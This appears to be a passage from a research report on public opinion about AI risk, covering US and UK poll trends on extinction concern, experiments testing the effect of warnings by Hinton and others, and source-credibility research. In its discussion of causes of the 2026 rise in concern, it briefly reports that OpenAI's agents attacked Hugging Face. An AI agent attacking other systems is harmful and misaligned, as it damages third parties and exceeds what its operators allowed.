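People also make up opinions on the spot. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many Americans changed their answers to policy questions from one interview to the next, apparently at random, and concluded that they had no real opinion. Annenberg has answers about AI from the same 1,241 people in early spring and summer 2026. Their two answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that nobody had moved relative to anyone else. The correlation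 for how often they used AI, a factual question, was 0.66. So views on AI in general are not random. Views on extinction may be less settled, since 18% of people in YouGov's spring poll were not sure how concerned they were about it, compared with 8% for job losses.

### The questions pollsters have repeated

All six series below are from the United States. Five span at least eleven months, and Annenberg's spans about four. The series in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) starts earliest. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the annual survey Gallup runs with Bentley University.

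| Pollster | Answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" | 37% (2021) | 52% (22–28 June 2026, 3,488 people) |
| Bentley-Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (19–23 March 2026, 1,397 people) |
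| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024, 4,767 people) | 30% (5 July – 1 August 2026, 5,154 people) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% (3 April 2023, 20,810 people) | 45% (31 March – 2 April 2026, 1,099 people) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% (17 February – 20 March 2026, 1,330 people) | 39% (16 June – 19 July 2026, 1,320 people) |

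Reported levels of concern differ partly because the surveys offer different answer choices. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Quinnipiac has no middle option, so many of the same people would have to pick a side. The anger measured in the Rutgers series also differs from worry, and it may be aimed at companies or politicians rather than at a danger.

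The general questions mostly moved towards pessimism, but the one about extinction got almost the same answer in 2026 as in 2023.

### Attitudes that improved while the warnings spread

The Bentley-Gallup results fit least well with the idea that attention produces concern. Between 2023 and 2025, Hinton appeared on 60 Minutes, won the Nobel Prize and kept repeating his warnings, while the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points. It then rose by eight points in one year. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved until 2025, when 31% had at least some, then fell to 27% in 2026.

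The trend among young adults differed from the national one. Among adults under 30, the share who saw more harm than good in AI was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Their concern was therefore already rising in 2025, when the country as a whole seemed least concerned. People under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, so the share among everyone older must have gone from roughly 43% in 2023 to 30% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Although the share rose more among the young in 2026, older people account for most of the national rise because there are about four times as many of them.

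Other survey series only partly agree with Gallup's. In March 2024, 42% of respondents to YouGov (2024) expected AI's effects on society to be negative. By December the figure had fallen to 34%, an improvement like Gallup's. But YouGov (2025) found 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June, and the spring 2026 poll found 46%. On this evidence, opinion became more negative in the first half of 2025 and then levelled off, whereas Gallup's 2025 reading was its most favourable. Quinnipiac's results support Gallup's, with an 11-point rise over roughly the same year. Pew found that concern among people aged 30 and over rose mainly in the first two years after 2021, which does not fit well with a jump in 2026, though concern kept rising among younger people.

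Concern might have fallen even further without the warnings, for example if millions of people were finding chatbots useful and harmless. Concern may also depend on current news rather than on how many warnings have accumulated, and searches for "AI extinction" did drop off after May 2023. Under either explanation, a weaker form of the claim could still be true, but the simple form, in which more views mean more worry, doesn't fit the two years to 2025.

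Comparisons between people at a single point in time seem to support the claim better. In a Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But worry may lead people to read more about AI. Self-reported knowledge is also unreliable. In a Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but daily users correctly judged only 49% of a set of statements about it, compared with 48% for the whole sample.

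### Fear of extinction since 2023

YouGov's extinction series tests Hinton's most distinctive warning more closely than Gallup's question, which concerns harm in general. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported the figure for late 2024, and the other figures come from YouGov, including its November 2023 poll. The 37% for March 2025 is probably from a survey of 5–7 March whose sample YouGov (2025) gives.

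| Date | People | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Both April 2023 polls followed the open letter that Bengio signed, so the subject was already in the news. But they took place before Hinton left Google, so 46% of Americans reported this fear before most of them could have heard of him. The lowest figure came less than two months after his Nobel Prize, and a ten-point fall is too large to be due to chance.

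The rise from 37% to 43% in spring 2025 is only just larger than chance could produce. Hinton's interview on The Diary of a CEO came out that June, but its viewers could have moved a national poll only very slightly, given the limit on direct effects. The shares of people who were *very* concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of face-to-face contact also rose by five points each over those months. A warning about extinction is unlikely to have made people more worried about losing face-to-face contact. A general worsening of attitudes towards AI, or a slightly more pessimistic sample in June, would explain all four changes.

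In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. Conservatives may have taken their view from him, heard fewer of the warnings, or disliked the people who gave them. Rutgers found a similar split in confidence in AI to act in the public interest, which stayed at 46% overall but fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

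### Jobs and deepfakes come before extinction

Extinction worries fewer people than more familiar dangers do. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, the shares who were very concerned about some of the possible results of AI were:

- misleading video and audio deepfakes, 63%
- political propaganda, 56%
- loss of jobs, 45%
- help for criminals, the nearest item to fraud, 39%
- the end of the human race, 18%

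The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll found the same order in October, after a month of news about researchers who feared that AI could kill everyone. Nearly three quarters of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 65% saw a high risk to many jobs, while extinction came last at 33%. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) a week after Hinton's September appearance on Newsnight. Most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Hinton himself attributes most of the risk to misuse.

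It is harder to tell how much loss of control worries people. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Few people would reject that goal, though, and respondents were about as likely to want the government to protect workers. One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said he didn't know where AI would end up and could do nothing to control it. A poll with questions only about extinction might count him as concerned but miss his main worry.

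Many Americans want slower development or stricter rules, whichever danger they have in mind. In the Associated Press poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's spring poll, 75% wanted more regulation. Support for a pause seems to vary little with the wording of the question. In YouGov's second poll in April 2023, 57% of respondents shown no arguments supported a six-month pause, compared with 61% of those shown arguments for it and 60% of those shown both sides' arguments. In Politico's 2026 poll, 48% favoured a pause, but that doesn't establish a decline, because the pollster and the question had changed.

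### Concern without salience

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and included AI. So roughly one in 14 of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about one in 18 of the rest. Allowing for rounding, those who expected extinction were hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a leading issue.

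Jain's explanation is that the danger remains theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He and his colleagues point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software and manufacturing, where AI is already in use. A less flattering explanation is that some respondents called extinction likely without believing it strongly enough to affect their behaviour. Others may believe it but, like Theusch, see nothing they can do about it.

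For about 90 years, Gallup has asked people to name the most important problem facing their country. This is a stricter test of salience because people answer in their own words. In 2025 Gallup asked the question in 107 countries. On average, 23% of people named the economy, more than twice as many as named any of the next most common answers, which were work, politics and security (Newsbomb, *Gallup*). About a third of Americans named politics and government (Associated Press, *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows*, 2026). Before the November 2026 elections, American voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, even after the warnings of that autumn (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

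Open questions can understate concern about AI and jobs. Someone who expects AI to replace her may answer "unemployment" or "the economy", and Gallup would count her under that answer. In Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), the share of Americans who called unemployment a very big problem rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026, and some of them were presumably thinking of AI. A person who fears extinction has no such everyday word for it, so that fear is less likely to be counted under another answer.

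### Worry in Britain

The pattern in Britain is similar, though surveys there have repeated fewer questions. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which 41% of the public were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it. Seven in ten were worried about its economic effects, and 57% expected widespread unemployment. Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity. These figures come from one survey, so they can't show whether fear had risen.

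Pollsters asked again when Hinton and others made headlines. On 10 September 2026, the day after Hinton's second Newsnight interview, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether that outcome was realistic. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed that month and presented its results as a response to the week's warnings.

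This timing can distort a trend. The Politico and CBS polls in America also took place within ten days of the interview. If pollsters ask about extinction mainly when it is in the news, they will measure alarm at its highest and miss its later decline. Surveys on a fixed schedule, such as Gallup's annual one, are less prone to this problem.

### Possible causes of the 2026 rise

People had several reasons to become more negative about AI in 2026, and the surveys fit some better than others.

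Fear for jobs is a plausible explanation for the rise in concern. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup's figure for the share who expected this over the next ten years rose from 73% to 79%. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried about technology making their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. CBS News also found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways. However, people who came to dislike AI for other reasons may also expect it to destroy jobs. In YouGov's polls, the share of workers concerned about losing their own jobs or hours barely changed, from 35% in July 2023 to 36% in spring 2026.

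Opposition to data centres grew faster than any general concern about AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area. Annenberg interviewed largely the same people twice and found that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while the share who expected AI to be bad for the country did not rise. People can evidently turn against a data centre without becoming more afraid of AI. Quinnipiac's poll offered opponents three practical reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

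Using AI could make people more or less worried about it. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% in under two years. Almost half of daily users were worried, about the same share as in the whole sample. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who fear it may avoid it. In April 2023, however, frequent users were more likely than people who never used AI to be concerned that it would end humanity (63% compared with 37%).

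The summer's security incidents came too late to explain much of the rise. Quinnipiac finished its interviews in March, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Semafor reported the Bentley-Gallup results on 29 July, so Gallup had probably finished most or all of its interviews before the attack became widely known. The incidents may have added to the anger that Rutgers measured in July and to the fear of hacking measured in October, though there is no earlier figure for the fear of hacking.

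Coxon's resignation and Hinton's reply to Derbyshire came later still. Earlier warnings could have played a part, but if fear of extinction had driven the change, that fear should have risen at least as fast as other worries. YouGov's figure for it went from 43% to 45% between June 2025 and spring 2026, well within the margin of error. But experts have also warned about jobs. Hinton predicts mass unemployment, and nearly six in ten people in the King's College survey agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Some of the fear for jobs may therefore come from expert warnings, so that fear and those warnings can't be treated as fully separate causes.

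A trend line can't settle how much each cause contributed. In its simplest form, the problem is

change in concern = effect of job fears + effect of data centres + effect of personal use + effect of incidents + effect of warnings + everything else.

The Bentley-Gallup series shows only the net change, an eight-point rise. Warnings might have added nothing, or they might have added ten points while useful chatbots took away two, and the survey results would be the same. More surveys would help separate the causes only if those causes rose and fell at different times, and in 2026 several of them grew together.

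Researchers could compare people who had been exposed to one cause of concern but not another, such as those who did and didn't live near a planned data centre. Self-selection would distort this comparison for warnings unless the researchers randomly assigned who saw them.

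## Experiments on people who see a warning

A researcher can get around self-selection by letting chance decide who sees a warning. If a coin toss sends half of 2,000 volunteers to a Hinton interview and half to a cookery programme, the two groups will be much alike in age, politics and how worried they already were. They will also be alike in ways that nobody thought to measure. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what they watched:

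effect of the warning = average worry in the group that saw it − average worry in the group that didn't.

It is cheaper to question the same people before and after they see the warning, but the result then mixes several things:

change = effect of the warning + effect of answering the same question twice + demand effect + everything else.

A demand effect arises when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to fit. This is an obvious risk when researchers ask participants about extinction, show them an article about it and then ask again. A control group accounts for the effect of being asked twice, because its members answer the same questions. It accounts for the demand effect only if its members also see something that hints as strongly at what the researchers hope to find.

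### The Existential Risk Observatory's studies

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about existential risk, used the cheaper method in some of the earliest research on these warnings. In December 2022 it ran ten online surveys in the United States and the Netherlands, each with 50 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do it. Each group then read one article or watched one video about AI danger and answered again.

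The Observatory counted a participant as more aware if she added AI to her list or moved it up. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of participants became more aware by this measure, with an average of 40%. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The first result is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it seems, because people who have just read that AI could cause extinction can easily add AI to a list of possible causes a few minutes later, whether or not they believe it. The second result is better evidence, though it too could partly reflect a demand effect.

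In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans and added a question about concern, with answers from 0 to 10.

| Item | Became more aware | Rise in estimated chance of extinction, in points | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI "going rogue" | 52% | About 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
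| CNBC, with Gary Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | 30–52% | About 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article about Hinton | About 30% | About 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video about the White House's response | About 30% | About 8 | 0.7 |

The only item about Hinton was at or near the bottom on every measure. The Observatory's explanation is trust, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, compared with 55% for the Fox article. But the items also differed in content, and a report on the White House's response is not the same kind of warning as Yudkowsky's essay.

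The groups were also too small to rank the items. If all seven items had worked equally well, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 19 percentage points between the best and worst of seven groups of 50. The actual gap was about 22 points. In the first study, the gap was 38 points, and chance would typically produce about 21 among ten groups, so some of those items probably worked better than others.

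The share of participants who wanted AI laboratories to stop training more advanced models for six months also rose, from 24% to 39%, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*. In YouGov's poll that month, which compared separate groups, arguments for a pause raised support by only four points. The two studies used different texts and answer choices, but a before-and-after study like the Observatory's would be likely to overstate the effect.

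A commenter on the study pointed out that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated, and asked how much anyone could infer from 300 people. The Observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change. The sample was large enough to test whether the items had any immediate effect on the answers, but not to establish differences between outlets.

### People who name AI without a prompt

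The first question in these surveys, asked before participants saw anything, doesn't mention AI, so it shows how many people connect AI with extinction unprompted. About 7% did so in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory has since repeated the question with about 300 Americans at a time and found 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. The last rise is larger than chance would explain. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and that summer's incidents caused it, but doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself, because some participants plainly don't take the questions seriously.

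This seems to conflict with YouGov's figure for concern about extinction, which was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023. But people who would have told a pollster in 2023 that they were somewhat concerned may now think of AI without being prompted. If so, the warnings and the news have made the fear easier to recall without making it more common. The samples could also explain part of the difference, since Prolific has many liberals, and liberals have become more worried about AI.

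### A dummy argument about music

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a study by the research group AI Impacts, gives some idea of how much people's answers change for no good reason. The group asked roughly 500 Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or largely powerless, showed each of them one of eleven short arguments, and then asked again. One argument was a dummy that the survey introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

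Participants rated the dummy argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Their opinion of an argument was therefore a poor guide to its effect on them, which is a problem for studies that rely on such opinions. Noah Wilson, for example, reports that 52% of participants in his pilot study became moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. A reader who is asked how much the article affected her can more or less infer what the researcher is looking for.

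The real arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 points. Across the survey, 20% of participants moved up, 15% moved down and 65% gave the same answer. The Observatory's measure counts only upward moves, so it would have classed a fifth of these people as more aware. The Observatory's full articles and videos may well have been more persuasive than short arguments, but some of its 40% must be upward moves offset by downward moves it didn't count.

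The argument from expert opinion did worst. It included experts' estimate of about a 5% chance of extinction, while the average participant had started at 24%, so readers who took the experts seriously had reason to lower their estimates.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

The strongest evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The paper tests a common complaint about people like Hinton, that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already doing, such as bias and misinformation.

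Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments on Prolific with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in wording would not affect the results.

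Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The last column adjusts for the number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, since with many tests, a few will look successful by chance.

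| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
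| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stay where they were. So five headlines made people take existential risk only slightly more seriously. Participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

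Only one result supports the complaint about distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. The third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce this. Its figures imply that it could have missed a fall of up to about 0.2 points, so a slight distraction is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

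The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* presents the results as showing what people worry about. The three ratings measure beliefs about what AI can do, what will happen and how much it would matter, and someone can raise her estimate of a danger without worrying about it. The Observatory's 0-to-10 question comes closer to measuring worry, although it's reasonable to expect worry to follow such beliefs.

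Distraction could also occur in institutions, where a survey of the public can't detect it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but adds that talk of extinction might still affect which problems regulators and funders take up. A legislature has limited time, so work on one problem could displace work on another even if voters can worry about both.

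### An audience at Harvard

Headlines take a minute or two to read, but Hinton's best-known interviews are much longer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is the closest thing to a study of a long warning. At the event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

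About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if nobody outside the AI companies intervened. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump makes the change look bigger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average, taking the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. Newcomers to the subject moved most:

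| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense, because people who know an argument well have less to learn from hearing it again. However, the 60% figure represents nine people, and the fall among experts represents two. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have decided that they hadn't known much before. That would produce some of the same pattern.

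Soares had no control group and was measuring the effect of his own talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to skip the second, the change among those who answered both would be larger than the change across the whole audience.

Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 people already agreed with the one-sentence statement that Hinton and Bengio signed in 2023, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a national YouGov poll from July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Attitudes may have changed by 2026, but a gap this large suggests that people came to the talk because they were already concerned. The event raised agreement to 96%, a difference of two or three people. It had a larger effect on strong agreement, which rose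 from 73% to 85%.

### Whether warnings change what people want or do

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, Johanna tested how warnings affect fear and support for policies in a controlled experiment on 1,200 Americans. Three randomly chosen groups each read a different version of an article about catastrophic AI risk, one frightening, one hopeful and one a mixture of the two.

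The frightening article raised people's sense of danger most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. That support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers found the hopeful article more credible and were more confident after reading it that regulation would work.

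Hinton now proposes a regulator of this kind. If Johanna's result holds generally, his later interviews may therefore win more support for regulation even if they frighten people less. But the result comes from a single dissertation that used one article for each tone, and Johanna warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment in which about half of 993 participants received information suggesting that unrestricted AI tools erode children's quantitative skills. Those participants went from thinking the tools helped to thinking they did harm, a shift of 0.43 standard deviations. Their demand for the tools hardly changed, but they became more supportive of restrictions that would apply to everyone. Parents may think it is worse for their child to be the only one without AI than for every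 child to use it. If worry about extinction works in the same way, it would affect votes and opinions on regulation long before it affected how many people use chatbots.

Few studies of AI warnings record what people do. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their 19 measures, but their article reports only the ratings of risk. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) has a good method for recording actions, although its subject is persuasion by chatbots. Participants could sign a petition, give away part of their payment for the study, or earn money for a campaign by clicking a button repeatedly for three pence a click. The clicking takes effort, so people who are only being polite to the researcher will probably not do it for long.

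Experiments with video are also at an early stage. In the Observatory's first study, videos worked better than articles. But in *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on international relations, an AI-generated video did not produce the strongest emotional response compared with text. Pictures may matter less than the argument. Brewer and Wilson found that people supported AI less after reading text that called it a "Pandora's box" than after reading text about social progress, while images of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves.

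*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered experiment that would show 1,500 people a video and then ask them about AI regulation and other subjects. The control group would watch a video on an unrelated economics topic, so that everyone sits through a lesson. The other videos are about technology and jobs, not extinction. The registry lists no results yet.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a consultancy held in July and August 2026, in which people recorded their reactions as they listened. It recommends that campaigners start with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then move on to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then raise catastrophe. Like the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, this helps a campaign choose its words, but there was no comparison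 group that heard no message, so it can't show how much the words changed opinion.

### How quickly the effects fade

None of the studies of AI warnings above reports surveying people again weeks later. The Harvard audience answered the second survey on the same evening, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants answered right after reading the headlines. The Observatory didn't measure how long its effects lasted, but said that in earlier research "about half of the measured effects tend to persist over time".

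That could mean very different things. If half of the Observatory's 6.8-point rise lasted indefinitely, it would leave a permanent 3.4 points. But if the effect kept halving, then

remaining effect = first effect × (1/2)^(weeks since the warning / weeks it takes to halve).

If the 6.8 points halved every two weeks (an invented rate), only 0.4 would remain after eight weeks, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

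Research on political advertising gives some reason to expect the effect of a warning to fade quickly. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded the Texas governor's campaign to start its television advertisements at randomly chosen times in different parts of the state. Daily polls showed that the advertisements won the governor a good deal of support, most of which disappeared within about a week. A long interview with a scientist may stay with people longer than a 30-second advertisement for a politician, and Hinton's listeners don't see constant advertisements from a rival campaign. But fading would help explain why concern about extinction fell in YouGov's polls between 2023 and 2024 while he kept giving interviews.

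Repetition could offset some of this. News outlets reported a new warning every few weeks in the autumn of 2026, so many people would have heard the next one before forgetting the last. Nobody has tested whether a tenth warning has as much effect as the first.

### People who choose to watch

Participants in an online experiment see a warning because somebody pays them to. Many would never have clicked on it at home. The experiment therefore measures an average over two kinds of people:

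average effect = (share who would choose to watch × effect on them) + (share who wouldn't × effect on them).

An interview on YouTube reaches only people who choose to watch it. Suppose 5% of a country's adults would choose to watch Hinton. Most of them are already worried, so the interview raises their estimate of the danger by 2 points, while it would raise everyone else's by 7. An experiment on a sample of the whole country would find an average effect of 6.75 points. Putting the interview on YouTube would raise the national average by 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 points. Both numbers would be correct, but only the second is relevant to the effect of 12 million views.

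The numbers are invented, but the Harvard study gives some support to the idea behind them, since most of the people who turned up were already convinced and the best informed changed their views least. The opposite is also possible, because a curious person who chooses the interview may listen more carefully than a paid participant who wants to finish the survey.

A study could find this out by giving people some choice over what they watch. Liu and colleagues built a website that looks and works like YouTube to study political polarisation. Participants answered questions, and a week later the researchers randomly assigned each one a first video and a recommendation system. After that, participants chose what to watch. Researchers could add videos of Hinton to the recommendations on the same site and measure who picks them, how long those people watch and whether their views change.

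Warnings outside an experiment also come with replies, so experiments that show the warning alone probably overstate its effect. A news article about Hinton may include Jensen Huang's rebuttal, and the top comment on a YouTube video of Hinton may be a joke at his expense. In its first, small round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimate of the danger while only 7 raised it. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

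Hoes and Gilardi's results may understate the effect of warnings. Their first control group read no headlines during the survey, but its members answered in February 2024, nine months after Hinton left Google and four months after he appeared on 60 Minutes. Many of them had presumably heard a warning already, so the experiment measured the effect of five more headlines but could not measure the effect of the earlier warnings.

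## What a Nobel Prize adds to a warning

In a phone call in October 2024, an interviewer from the Nobel organisation asked Hinton whether the prize would make a difference. Hinton hoped it would make him "more credible" when he says that language models understand what they are saying. Nobel Prize Outreach's introduction to the call describes a hope that people will take his fears more seriously. The two hopes are related, but a person can accept that language models understand what they are saying without thinking them dangerous.

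Researchers can test whether people believe a laureate more readily than someone else. Experiments on audiences can't show whether people *should* believe him more, because that depends on what he knows about the future of AI.

### What people infer from the speaker

Information about who is speaking, called a source cue, can change how people judge a message. Psychologists usually distinguish between a speaker's expertise (ability to know the truth) and trustworthiness (willingness to tell it).

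In the classic study, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave American students articles on four disputed subjects, including whether anyone could yet build a nuclear submarine. Some students saw the submarine article credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw it credited to Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. Across the four subjects, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's position when the source was credible, compared with 7% when it wasn't. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source. If warnings about AI work in the same way, Hinton's standing may make his warning more persuasive mainly on the day people hear the interview.

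Oppenheimer and Pravda differ much more in credibility than Hinton with a Nobel Prize and Hinton without one. In a 1993 meta-analysis of many such experiments, Elizabeth Wilson and Daniel Sherrell found that changing the source explained 9% of the variation in persuasion on average, and that replacing a non-expert with an expert explained 16%. These averages come from studies with statistically significant results, so the true effects are probably smaller.

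A famous name also matters more to people who have little reason to think hard. Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981). Students heard a proposal for a compulsory final exam, attributed either to a commission led by a Princeton professor or to a high school class. Students who thought the exam would start in ten years, after they had left, relied mainly on the source, while those who thought it would start the next year relied mainly on the quality of the arguments. Most people probably treat extinction more like the distant exam, so the prize may most affect viewers like Ruth, who listened while she cooked.

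People also trust a speaker more if he seems to be arguing against his own interest. In a 1966 study by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a fictional criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs similarly reported in *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018) that corrections of false claims worked best when they came from Republican politicians, whose party tends to doubt the science.

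Hinton fits this pattern, since he spent his career developing the technology and left Google before criticising it freely. But he gave up less than the story suggests, because he was 75 and told the BBC it was time to retire.

### The missing experiment on the prize

The best evidence on the effect of a laureate's name comes from economics. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber, Sabiou Inoua and colleagues sent one finance paper to more than 500 reviewers. Inoua, then little known, had written it with Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics. Among reviewers who saw only Inoua's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 23% of those who saw only Smith's.

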